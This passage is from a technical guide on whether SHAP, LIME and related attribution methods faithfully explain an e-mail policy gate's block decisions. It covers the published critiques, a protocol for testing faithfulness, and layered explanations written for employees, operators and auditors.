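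M's SHAP value nevertheless cannot be 0. Fix some set S of the other facts at the e-mail's values. Let a₁(S) be the share of matching requests that the gate allows from managed devices, and a₀(S) the share it allows from unmanaged ones. Before we add M, the allowed share is the average of the two, and afterwards it is a₁(S). Adding M therefore raises the allowed share by

[a₁(S) − a₀(S)] / 2

This is never negative, and it is positive when S is empty, because the gate allows at least one e-mail only if it comes from a managed device. M's Shapley value is a weighted average of these terms, so it must be positive, which favours "allow".

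The same argument applies to any fact in a blocked request whose current value can help get an e-mail allowed but can never cause a block. Irrelevant facts with non-zero attributions will therefore be common at ordinary gates, where most requests have something in their favour.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for n facts, roughly 2^(2^(n−1)) or more rules have this problem for at least one request. This minimum is only about the square root of the number of possible rules. With five facts, it is about 65,000 rules out of 4.3 billion. The true count may be far higher, as it is with four facts, but the proof does not show that the problem is common in larger rules.

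The opposite mistake, giving a relevant fact a value of 0, could do more harm because readers tend to skip zeros. One of their examples translates into a gate that blocks e-mails with confidential attachments when the sender is in the office, and e-mails to external recipients when she is elsewhere. For a confidential e-mail from the office to an outsider, SHAP gives the attachment 0.375, the recipient 0.125 and the location 0, even though the location determines which check applies. If the sender swaps the attachment for a public one, the gate allows the e-mail from the office but blocks it from her home.

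Explaining a score instead of a verdict doesn't remove the problem. Létoffé and colleagues give a two-feature example, rescaled here to resemble a gate's score. The score is 0.60 whenever the first fact is true. When the first fact is false, the score is 0.70 if the second is true and 0.30 if it isn't. For a request with both facts true, changing only the second leaves the score at 0.60, while changing only the first raises it to 0.70. But SHAP gives the first fact 0 and the second 0.05. The first fact raises the average score by 0.05 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.05 when it is added second, so its contributions cancel. Létoffé and colleagues also construct smooth models with the same defect, which answers the objection that such examples depend on sudden jumps. They don't measure how often trained models have this defect.

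### Whether SHAP answers a different question

SHAP's arithmetic is correct in all of these examples. SHAP compares a request with the background, and a managed device makes a block less likely than it is for the average e-mail in a 50/50 background, so M's attribution should be negative. A reader who keeps the minus sign will correctly conclude that the device counted in the employee's favour.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence. In their example with four facts, an irrelevant fact gets 0.17 and each of the three relevant facts gets −0.12. They argue that the difference in sign does not justify the irrelevant fact's score, because that fact is not needed to keep the decision or to change it. A reader also cannot use the sign to filter out irrelevant facts, because under 55% of the rules they checked, at least one request had an irrelevant and a relevant fact with the same sign.

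They also quote an early paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get an attribution of 0. That promise holds if influence means changing the average output for some set of fixed facts, but fails if it means belonging to a reason for this particular decision. The intended meaning is unclear from the quoted wording.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the results to features with more than two values and to gates with more than two verdicts. It also proves that a smallest set of changes that alters a decision never includes an irrelevant feature. This proof is weak as independent evidence because it follows almost directly from the duality between minimal sufficient reasons and smallest changes, but it shows why the employee should care about relevance.

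Each side is right about the question it has in mind. An operator who wants to know how a blocked e-mail differed from typical traffic can use M's value, but an employee who sees it listed under the heading "most important reasons" will be misled.

We can change the calculation so that irrelevant facts always get 0. For example, we could set v(S) to 1 if the facts in S are sufficient for the block and to 0 otherwise. M then gets 0, and E, C and N get 1/3 each. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes a new definition and reports that it avoids all the known unsatisfactory cases. But the version based on sufficiency still gives A and B 0.5 each under both "and" and "or", so an employee would also need the reasons themselves.

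### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general result for inputs with many possible values, such as the number of recipients. It concerns whether someone who sees only an attribution can predict how the output will respond to a small change in a feature. People often assume that they can. For example, the paper quotes a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

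The theorem covers methods that are both complete, meaning they satisfy Shapley's efficiency property, and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP is both. LIME is not complete, because its coefficients don't have to add up exactly, so the theorem does not cover it.

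There are two further assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the small range the user asks about, and some of the background must lie outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

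Suppose the user wants to know whether removing a few recipients would lower the score. She may use any procedure she likes to turn the attribution into a yes or a no, including one that involves chance. Her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly answers yes, for whichever "yes" model gives her the most trouble. Her specificity is the same for "no" models. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

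A coin toss already achieves a total of 1, so in the worst case the attribution is worth no more than a coin toss.

Three imaginary gates show why. Each reads only the number of recipients and blocks an e-mail if its score is 0.8 or higher. Every e-mail in the background data has one recipient.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 1 recipient | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Score with 18 recipients | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
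| Score with 20 recipients (this e-mail) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Score with 22 recipients | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| SHAP value for the number of recipients | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

Gates 1 and 2 have the same attribution, but removing two recipients gets the e-mail through one gate and raises its score at the other. Gates 1 and 3 respond identically to small changes, but their attributions are 0.53 and 0. With only one feature, SHAP's value is the e-mail's score minus the score it would have with one recipient, and neither score shows what happens between 18 and 22 recipients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the request and any attribution, some model in the class has both. They build this model by adjusting its behaviour far from the request until the average gives the chosen attribution.

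The theorem does not apply to the example rule, because a yes/no fact has only two possible values. But the "and" and "or" gates show the same failure with yes/no facts, because they have the same attributions but respond differently to a single change.

A worst case may be rare, so the paper also looks at averages. For one very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve between a quarter and half of the time. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, the researchers trained ten neural networks per dataset and explained 20 examples for each. They then moved one feature at a time and recorded how the output changed. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at predicting whether the output was sensitive to it at all. The results were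 similar for moves from 1% to 50% of a feature's range, so they are not limited to tiny changes.

LIME and two gradient-based methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not on the images. But the experiments drew LIME's copies from close around the example being explained, and the software does not centre them there by default, so this result does not show that LIME's default settings work well for tables.

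Direct queries remain possible under the theorem. To find out whether removing recipients would help, the analyst can remove some and run the gate again. The paper works out how many queries this takes if the score has a known maximum slope L. If a feature can move by up to δ and the analyst wants to detect a change in the score of at least ε, then n random queries never raise a false alarm and detect the change with probability

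1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If the score has a maximum slope of 1 and a feature can move by 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting a score change of 0.01. If ten such features can move together, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries according to the paper, or more than five hours at one second per query. Direct queries are therefore best for a precise question about a few features. The analyst has to query the score rather than the verdict, because the verdict jumps at the threshold and has no maximum slope.

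### Influence and justification

An attribution can correctly show what moved a gate's score without showing that the policy justifies using that feature. If a classifier raises an e-mail's score because someone sent it at 2 a.m., a faithful explanation will list the sending time. But the company's policy may allow working at night. If so, an auditor who reads "sending time: 0.30" has learned that the gate responds to something outside the policy, and she should investigate that as a fault instead of accepting it as a reason for the block.

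The verdict can still be right. For example, the classifier may have relied on a signature line in an e-mail that also contained a confidential file with no approval on record. The policy justifies blocking that e-mail, but the gate blocked it because of the signature, and may let the next confidential file through under a different one. If an operator rewrote the explanation in the policy's terms, people would find it more acceptable, but it would be less faithful to how the gate decided.

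Even for the example rule, neither SHAP nor the minimal sufficient reason contains the whole justification. E, C and N are equally necessary for the block, but they have different roles in the policy. The company allows staff to write to outsiders and, with approval, to send them confidential files, so E and C only establish that the sender needed approval, and the breach is that she didn't have it. With the company's traffic as the background, SHAP gave the confidential attachment 0.53 and the missing approval 0.08, so an employee could easily conclude that she was wrong to attach the file. Explaining what she did wrong requires quoting the policy clause.

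Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found in *Influence Is Not Authority* that when a gate uses a causal signal to guard AI agents, the signal can show what influenced an action but doesn't reliably show whether the user had authorised it.

An attribution can conceal an influence that the policy forbids. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that someone can build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless under both methods.

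### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin would avoid these problems by not using models that need post-hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues against using an opaque model for an important decision if an interpretable one performs equally well. She thinks one that performs equally well often exists, especially for structured data with meaningful features. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

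She also argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it is wrong for some inputs, users cannot be sure that it is right for their own.

This dilemma is convincing for an explanation of a whole model but not for an explanation of one decision. {E, C, N} is an exact reason for blocking the employee's e-mail, yet it omits what the full rule does with unmanaged devices. An explanation can therefore be completely correct about one request without replacing the model. In practice, however, proving that a set of facts is sufficient is usually infeasible for a large neural network. LIME and SHAP are feasible because they don't attempt this proof, so Rudin's worry still applies to the models that most need explaining.

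A readable model may still need a summary, as the policies with thousands of rules and the gate with 20 flags did. This doesn't justify opaque gates, because an operator can check a summary against written rules but not against an opaque classifier.

Post-hoc methods can also help developers find faults in a model, a use to which her argument hardly applies. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to discover that a classifier relied on words such as "Posting". Explanations used this way can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because the developer tests each suspicion before acting on it, which a blocked employee usually can't do.

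The most serious objection to an interpretable gate is that it would probably lose accuracy on text. A short rule can use the facts in the example rule directly, but a gate that must decide whether a message reveals a trade secret has only the message's words. A short list of rules about words would probably miss paraphrases that a language model would catch. Rudin's evidence comes from structured data, so it does not settle how much accuracy an interpretable gate would lose on text.

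Her argument still applies to part of such a gate. A company can use a language model to decide whether the attachment is confidential, then pass the answer to a written rule that makes the final decision. The employee can then see which facts led to the block and challenge any that are wrong. This won't work for a policy that nobody can break down into facts, such as a ban on anything that might embarrass the company.

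Rudin's argument is stronger for gates that already use structured facts. For example, the operator of the zero-trust gate for AWS could have explained almost the whole score from its weights, without a second, opaque classifier. All the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues studied work on a linear model, but its weights already show how the score will change when an input changes. Jessica (2023) makes this complaint in the title of a blog post, *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it*, which covers a conference talk on the limits of explaining deep models.

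An operator who wants to keep an opaque classifier that takes structured facts as input should therefore first train a short rule list or a weighted sum on the same labelled requests. If the simpler model makes about as many mistakes on requests that neither model has seen, she has little reason to keep the classifier. If it makes many more, she can state how much accuracy the company gains from a gate whose reasons it can only estimate.

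## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An operator who keeps an opaque gate has to check her explanations without knowing the true reasons for its decisions. The easiest tests to run look for contradictions within the explanation. Stronger tests change the request or the gate and compare the result with what the explanation predicts. She should run the easier tests first, because she can reject an explanation that fails them without running the others.

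### Repeating the explanation

The analyst first reruns the method on the same request with new random seeds and, for SHAP, with new samples from the same background data. If the main reason changes between runs, she needs more altered copies of the request before she tests anything else. A few runs may not reveal this instability. For example, if a fact drops off the list of reasons in 20% of runs, the chance of never seeing it drop off is 11% with ten runs and 1% with twenty.

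A new background sample from the same mail traffic should give similar SHAP values, but a different kind of background can legitimately give different ones. We replaced the 50/50 background with a harmless request, so the change in M's SHAP value from −0.27 to 0 was not a failure.

Passing this test shows very little. A program that printed "confidential attachment" for every blocked e-mail would pass perfectly.

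Some researchers instead change the request slightly and expect the explanation to stay similar. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) challenges this definition and proposes a measure that also considers how similar the model's outputs are. Under the example rule, adding an approval changes only one fact but lifts the block, so the explanation should change too. Even when the outputs are the same, the explanations may need to differ. The gate blocks the unapproved e-mail from both a managed and an unmanaged laptop, but there is an additional reason for the block when the laptop is unmanaged.

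*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) raises a similar objection to a test that compares explanations of the same text in several languages and gives higher scores to explanations that match. The model may rely on different cues in different languages, in which case faithful explanations would also differ.

### Checking the score and the total

LIME's surrogate should give the request about the same score as the gate does, and on the same side of the threshold. With default settings, the surrogate gives the blocked e-mail 0.40 and the gate gives it 1, so the explanation fails. An analyst who tested the surrogate only on altered copies of the e-mail could miss this. With a threshold of 0.5, the surrogate misclassifies the e-mail but correctly classifies all four copies that differ from it by one fact. It gives 1.23 to the copy with an unmanaged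 device, which the gate blocks, and 0.23 to each of the other three, which the gate allows.

SHAP values should add up to the gate's score minus the base value. An analyst should check this against the score the gate logged at the time, because KernelSHAP forces its values to add up for whatever function it is given. A mismatch with the log can reveal that she explained the wrong model, class or unit, as in the preprint on the zero-trust gate for AWS.

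A correct total doesn't show that the method divided it correctly. If the baseline is a harmless request with a value of 0, someone could assign 1 to the managed device and 0 to E, C and N. These values would add up to the correct total even though every one of them is wrong.

### Deleting and keeping features

The next test changes the input. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines two measures. Let R be the features that the explanation lists, and f the gate's score for the verdict it gave:

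comprehensiveness = f(request) − f(request without R)

sufficiency = f(request) − f(only R)

High comprehensiveness is good, because deleting the true reasons should lower the score. Low sufficiency is good, because the reasons alone should keep the score up. Here are the results for the blocked e-mail when we replace each deleted fact with true or false half the time:

| Facts listed | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
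|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| E and C | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| E, C and N | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 1 | 0 |

SHAP with this same background ranks M first by absolute value. An explanation that listed only M would do worse than one fact picked at random, which averages 0.375 for comprehensiveness and 0.5 for sufficiency. If the analyst lists the facts with positive values, she gets E, C and N, which have the best scores in the table. She should decide how to treat negative values before she sees the results.

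She must also decide how many features to list. *ERASER* uses the average number of words that people marked in each dataset, and also reports scores averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. LIME beat random rankings on both measures for all seven datasets. Rankings by gradient, which measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in each word, had mixed results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. They did better than random rankings on comprehensiveness (0.024 against 0.000) but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.031 against 0.005). These gaps are small, but an analyst who ran only one test would have ranked the two methods differently depending on which test she chose.

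*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In the table, for example, listing all four facts scores better than listing only E and C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, because deleting M brings in unmanaged devices, which the gate blocks.

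Their proof also covers infidelity, which measures how well an attribution predicts changes in the score:

infidelity = average of (attributions of the changed facts, added up − actual drop in the score)²

A lower infidelity is better. Suppose one explanation of the blocked e-mail gives E, C and N a value of 1 each, as LIME nearly does with a very narrow kernel, and another gives them 1/3 each, as SHAP does with the harmless request as its baseline. Both give M a value of 0. If the analyst changes one fact at a time, the first explanation scores better, with an infidelity of 0 against 0.33. If she instead tosses a coin for each fact to decide whether to change it, the second scores better, with 0.27 against 1.94.

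Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the analyst must justify three choices: which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable result, and how to combine the results. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. One bank has proposed choosing the reasons by their average Shapley contribution, and they find that the setting justifies some parts of this procedure but does not settle others. For the e-mail gate, a notice that tells the employee what to change should be tested against single changes, since she will probably make only one.

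Comprehensiveness can be misleadingly low when more than one reason is sufficient for a decision. For the unapproved e-mail from an unmanaged laptop, the device alone is enough for a score of 1, but deleting it leaves the score at 1 because the e-mail still lacks an approval. An explanation that lists only the device therefore has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness, although it is incomplete rather than false.

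*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results also depend on whether the analyst measures confidence in the predicted class or in the correct one. If a gate blocks a harmless e-mail, the analyst should measure the score for "block". Deleting the true cause of the mistake raises the score for "allow", the correct label, so an analyst who tracked that score would wrongly judge a good explanation to be unfaithful.

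### Inputs the gate never meets

Deleting a field can leave a trained gate with an input unlike any in its training data. If the score falls, the field may have mattered, or the gate may have scored the unfamiliar input unreliably.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They trained a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most images, and the unfamiliar input caused most of the original network's drop in accuracy.

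*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that unfamiliar inputs can entirely explain an attribution's apparent faithfulness. Hooker and colleagues make the weaker claim that, without retraining the model, nobody can tell whether its performance drops after features are removed because the inputs are unfamiliar or because the features were informative.

ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls. It was tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The features were deleted in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all twelve useless features were gone.

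Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but it also shows that retraining can miss features the original model used. All 16 features contained the same source of noise, so the original model could use the twelve "useless" ones to cancel the noise in the other four. Deleting the twelve probably hurt that model because it relied on them. Retraining shows which information a new model could do without, but someone explaining a block wants to know what the existing gate used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanations.

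Retraining can also distort the test, because the choice of which fields to blank can reveal the original decision. Suppose an explanation method marks the approval field in blocked e-mails and the recipient field in allowed ones. After the analyst blanks the marked fields, a new gate can learn that a blank approval field means "block". Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed region leaks information in this way on images and strongly affects the results. Their alternative, ROAD, reduces the leak and needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%.

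Even ROAD may favor smooth explanations over faithful ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed explanations with filters that use no information about the model, and this improved the ROAD score in most comparisons. The result casts doubt on earlier rankings too. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a ROAR test on small images showed no loss of accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Methods with smooth maps did much better, and smoothing another method's maps brought it close to the best scores. DeepSHAP may have ranked the pixels poorly, or the pixels it ranked highest may have been easy to do without because they were scattered.

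An operator who trains her own gate can also train it on masked text, in which some or all of the words are hidden. Madsen and colleagues mask random words, anywhere from none to all of them, in half of each training batch. The model is then used to missing words, and the analyst tests the same model that she will use. Madsen and colleagues also run a statistical check for unfamiliar inputs, and count an explanation as faithful only if masking its top-ranked words hurts accuracy more than masking random ones. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also relies on extra training and reports that it greatly reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an attribution predict the effects of masking and that the model have seen masked text in training.

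None of this helps with a gate that belongs to another company. The analyst can fill the gaps with realistic values from a second model, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that she must then verify that model too.

No reply has settled the objection for trained classifiers. The best compromise is to delete only a few features, fill the gaps with values from real requests, and delete the same number of random features as a control. Deleting many features makes the test uninformative, because if random deletion already lowers accuracy to 0.5%, no ranking can lower it noticeably further. LEG's masking test lacked a random control. Even with a control, the listed features may be the ones whose removal produces the most unusual inputs for the gate, so beating random deletion by a small margin is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

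### Rerunning the gate on the implied change

The analyst can avoid strange inputs by testing a change that somebody could make in practice. She writes down what the explanation predicts, such as "adding an approval lifts the block", then changes the e-mail and runs the gate again. An attribution needs this written prediction because its numbers don't show how the gate's output will change. For example, SHAP's value of 0.23 for the missing approval has the right sign, but the score falls by 1 when the employee gets an approval.

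Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*, ran an early version of this test on a neural network that grants or denies access. The network used eight pieces of metadata about the user and eight about the resource, all synthetic. They ranked these over fifty granted requests with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each piece of metadata along a path from a reference input to the real one.

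Nobi and colleagues then took all 4,581 requests that the network had denied for one operation and copied in values from a single granted request, starting with the top-ranked field. About 5% of the requests gained access after one change and about a third after two. The share rose to more than half, then fell below 40% with the sixth change. They suggest that so many changes had produced requests unlike the training data.

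The result shows that the top-ranked fields could affect access, but not that the ranking was good. Copying all sixteen values would turn every request into the granted one, so any order must eventually reach 100%. A good ranking should get there faster than a random one, but the experiment with 4,581 requests didn't compare the two. That comparison would have been worth running because Hooker and colleagues had found Integrated Gradients no better than a random ranking on images. The test also used one overall ranking, so it provides little evidence about an explanation of a single denial. An employee who was told only the top-ranked field and changed it would still have been denied about 95% of the time.

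The rerun is strongest when the analyst tests each explanation on the request it explains. For the unapproved e-mail from an unmanaged laptop, compared with a harmless request from a managed device, SHAP assigns 0.75 to the unmanaged device and 0.08 to each of E, C and N. An operator might turn this into the advice "Switch to a managed laptop." But the gate still blocks the e-mail when the request is rerun with that change, so she should not send that advice, even though the SHAP values are correct.

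The analyst should also change facts that the explanation omits, as she would when testing a judge's written reason. Otherwise she could confirm that removing the attachment changes the gate's decision but never discover that adding an approval would change it too.

### Planting a known rule

To compare an explanation with a correct answer, the analyst has to build a gate whose reasons she knows. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with simple models. Madsen and colleagues review two other approaches, one that uses fully artificial tasks and one that adds a misleading cue to real datasets.

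The operator of an e-mail gate could test LIME or SHAP by adding a meaningless code to the footers of 200 training e-mails, labeling them all "block", and training a copy of the classifier. She then adds the code to 100 e-mails that the copy allows. If the copy now blocks 95 of them, it has learned to block e-mails with the code, and she can count how often the method ranks the code first for those 95. If she skipped this check and an explanation left out the code, she couldn't tell whether the method had missed it or the copy had never learned it.

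If she can't retrain the gate, she can put a small program in front of it that blocks any e-mail with the code and otherwise returns the gate's verdict. She then uses LIME or SHAP to explain the decisions of the program and gate together. She should also plant two codes that trigger a block only when both appear, and two that each trigger it alone, because a method may find a single code but miss a combination.

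The example rule can also serve as a planted rule. On the blocked e-mail, SHAP fails the test with the 50/50 background but passes when the background is the harmless request from a managed device, so the result depends on the settings as well as the method.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If a method can't find a code that decides the verdict by itself, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler influences. But a method that passes may still give unfaithful explanations of the real gate. One of the studies that Madsen and colleagues review concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and a planted code is a clearer signal than most of what a classifier learns from real e-mail.

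The analyst can also test whether the explanations depend on what the gate has learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods for explaining image classifiers can be insensitive to the model's parameters or its training labels. For the e-mail gate, she would shuffle the "block" and "allow" labels in the training data, train a new copy, and explain the same requests. If the explanations hardly change, they don't reflect what the gate had learned.

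### Agreement between methods

If LIME and SHAP give the same ranking, that does not establish that either is faithful. Madsen and colleagues trace the use of agreement as evidence of faithfulness to Jain and Wallace, who argued in 2019 that two methods would be unlikely to agree unless both were faithful. Jain and Wallace found little agreement between the methods they compared, and they acknowledged that their argument assumes the methods are faithful to begin with.

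The blocked e-mail shows that agreement between methods can mislead. LIME with default settings and SHAP with the 50/50 background rank the four facts identically, with M first and the other three tied, but M played no part in the block. They agree because both replace facts independently and so generate many e-mails from unmanaged devices, which the gate always blocks. The 91.4% agreement that the zero-trust preprint reports for the AWS gate is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because its two methods explained different models.

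Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites Krishna and colleagues (2022) on how methods disagree about feature rankings, and Koenen and Wright (2024) on how the choice of baseline affects that disagreement. If two methods disagree, the analyst should first check that they explain the same output with the same replacement values. If they do, she can rerun the gate on a change for which they predict different results, to see which method is wrong.

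### Truth about the gate and truth about the world

A faithful explanation may show that a gate blocks e-mails sent at night, but not that such e-mails are more dangerous. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% made the mistake of treating an explanation of a model as evidence about the world.

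They then tested how often the inference would have been correct by simulating 81 datasets of 5,000 records each, with known relationships between the features and the outcome. They trained the best model they could find for each dataset and checked whether SHAP and LIME showed the right direction of each feature's effect and ranked the features in the right order.

Both methods did well on average but badly on some datasets. SHAP's ranking score, on which 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation, fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is close to guessing. Even accurate models produced poor matches, so a user would have had no obvious warning. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of the poor matches.

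The ranking score mostly measures whether the model learned the right relationships, so these failures don't show that SHAP or LIME misdescribed the models. Wang and colleagues got the correct ranking by applying the same explanation method to the true process. A model that copied the process perfectly would therefore score 1 even if LIME described it poorly.

Models with similar accuracy can rely on different features. Wang and colleagues compared ten models trained on one dataset, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. SHAP ranked the same feature first for one model and eleventh of twenty for another. Both explanations could be faithful. For example, if only contractors use a particular device model, one e-mail gate might rely on the device model and another on employment status.

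The more the SHAP rankings of such models agreed, the better they matched the true ranking, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets. The correlation between agreement on the direction of effects and matching the true direction was only 0.33. An operator who wants to claim that a sign predicts dangerous e-mail can therefore train several equally accurate gates and check whether they all rely on it. If they don't, she should drop the claim about danger, but the explanation of her own gate may still be correct.

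### A test protocol

No standard protocol exists. Seth and Sankarapu complain that evaluators can adjust a test's settings until they get the result they want, so the operator should fix the gate version, background, number of listed features and pass marks before testing. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point for the e-mail gate.

| Test | Cases | Result that forbids release |
|---|---|---|
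| Planted rules | 20 requests for each of three rules: one code, two codes needed together, either of two codes | The method misses a code or ranks an unrelated field above it in more than one of the 20 |
| Repeats | Every explanation, 10 runs with new seeds and background samples | The listed reasons change between runs, even with more copies |
| Score and total | Every explanation | The surrogate falls on the wrong side of the threshold, or the SHAP total doesn't match the logged score |
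| Deletion | 60 blocked requests, each with 10 random deletions as controls | The listed features do no better than random ones on average |
| Rerun | Every explanation if calls are cheap, otherwise the same 60 requests | A change that the explanation recommends leaves the block in place, or changing an omitted fact lifts it |

If a method fails the planted-rule test or the deletion test, the operator should release none of the explanations it produces with those settings. A poor deletion score for one request is a reason to investigate, because a duplicate reason or a strange input can cause it. If an explanation fails any of the other tests, the operator should withhold it. If she reruns only a sample and one fails, she also can't assume the untested explanations are safe.

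If 60 cases produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. One failure in the 60 raises that limit to about 8%, and lowering it to 1% takes 300 cases with no failures. The operator needs separate samples for managed and unmanaged devices to make this claim about each group.

Rerunning 60 e-mails through a language-model judge takes 3,000 calls if she runs each original and its four changed copies ten times, or 50 minutes at one second per call. She should keep the results even when the explanation fails the test. If the gate allowed the e-mail every time an approval was on file, she can tell the employee that without knowing how the gate reached its first decision.

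## Reporting the explanation to the user, the operator and the auditor

Once an explanation has passed its tests, the operator has to word it for readers who will use it differently. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), a consultation draft from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and its national AI institute (The Alan Turing Institute), suggests presenting an explanation in layers, with the most relevant information first and the rest easy to reach. For a policy gate, there can be separate layers for the user, the operator and the auditor.

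### Three versions for the blocked e-mail

Suppose the gate is a classifier that reads the four facts and blocks at 0.80. It scores every e-mail from an unmanaged device 0.95. From a managed device, it scores an e-mail 0.83 if E, C and N are all true and 0.05 otherwise. Its decisions therefore match the example rule, and the employee's e-mail scores 0.83. She gets this message:

> We did not send your e-mail. It would have sent a confidential file to someone outside the company, and we found no approval. You can get an approval, remove the file, or write to a colleague instead. We tried each of these changes on your e-mail, and any one of them is enough. If the file isn't confidential, the security desk can correct its label.

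The message to the user leaves out the device and the score because she can't use them. It includes where to go if a fact is wrong, because the faithfulness tests can't detect a mislabelled file.

If the explanation failed its tests, the operator should tell the employee that there is no reliable explanation for the gate's decision yet and that a person will look at the e-mail.

The operator's version gives the numbers:

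> The classifier scored this e-mail 0.83, and the block threshold is 0.80. No deny rule fired. The comparison e-mail is internal, comes from a managed device, has a public attachment and an approval on file, and scores 0.05. SHAP attributes 0.26 of the difference in score to each of the external recipient, the confidential attachment and the missing approval, and 0 to the device. Changing any one of those three facts lowered the score to 0.05. Changing the device raised it to 0.95.

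Without the last two sentences, an operator whose gate escalates any score above 0.5 might subtract 0.26 from 0.83, get 0.57, and expect the gate to send the e-mail to a person even after it has an approval. The gate actually allows the e-mail once it has an approval.

The auditor needs enough detail to repeat the work:

| Field | Entry for the blocked e-mail |
|---|---|
| Decision | Block, with its identifier and time |
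| Gate | Versions of the classifier and the policy; the stage that blocked |
| Input | M, E, C and N all true, with the address, file label and approval search behind them |
| Output and threshold | 0.83; block at 0.80 |
| Function explained | The classifier's score, as a probability |
| Method | SHAP with independent replacement; software version |
| Background | The harmless request, stored in full |
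| Seed and sample size | No seed, because the analyst evaluated all 16 combinations |
| Result | Base value 0.05; E, C and N 0.26 each; M 0 |
| Tests | Total matches the logged score; each of the three changes lifts the block; changing the device does not; latest planted-rule and deletion results for these settings |
| Messages | The exact words sent to the employee and to the agent |
| Release | Who approved the explanation, and when |

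If the method draws samples, the record should also give the seed, the number of copies and how much the values varied between runs. A LIME record needs the kernel width as well. The analyst should list any other backgrounds she tried, since an auditor who sees only one can't tell whether she picked it for its result.

The record should state the operator's pass marks next to the test results. Seth and Sankarapu argue that without standard measures of explanation quality, companies will struggle to ensure that their systems meet legal requirements. An auditor therefore has no accepted pass mark to compare the results with, and has to judge whether the operator's were strict enough.

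### Sentences the evidence supports

An accurate number can still end up in a sentence that claims too much.

| The evidence supports | This claims too much |
|---|---|
| The score fell from 0.83 to 0.05 when we added an approval. | The gate blocked the e-mail because of the missing approval. |
| Compared with a harmless e-mail, SHAP credits the attachment with 0.26 of a 0.78 rise in the score. | The attachment was a third of the reason. |
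| The device gets a value of 0 against this background. | The gate ignores the device. |
| The gate allowed this e-mail when we removed the file. | The gate will allow any e-mail without a confidential file. |
| The judge model gave the missing approval as its reason. | The judge model blocked the e-mail because it lacked an approval. |
| We found no failures in 60 tested explanations, so the failure rate is probably below 5%. | Our explanations are accurate. |
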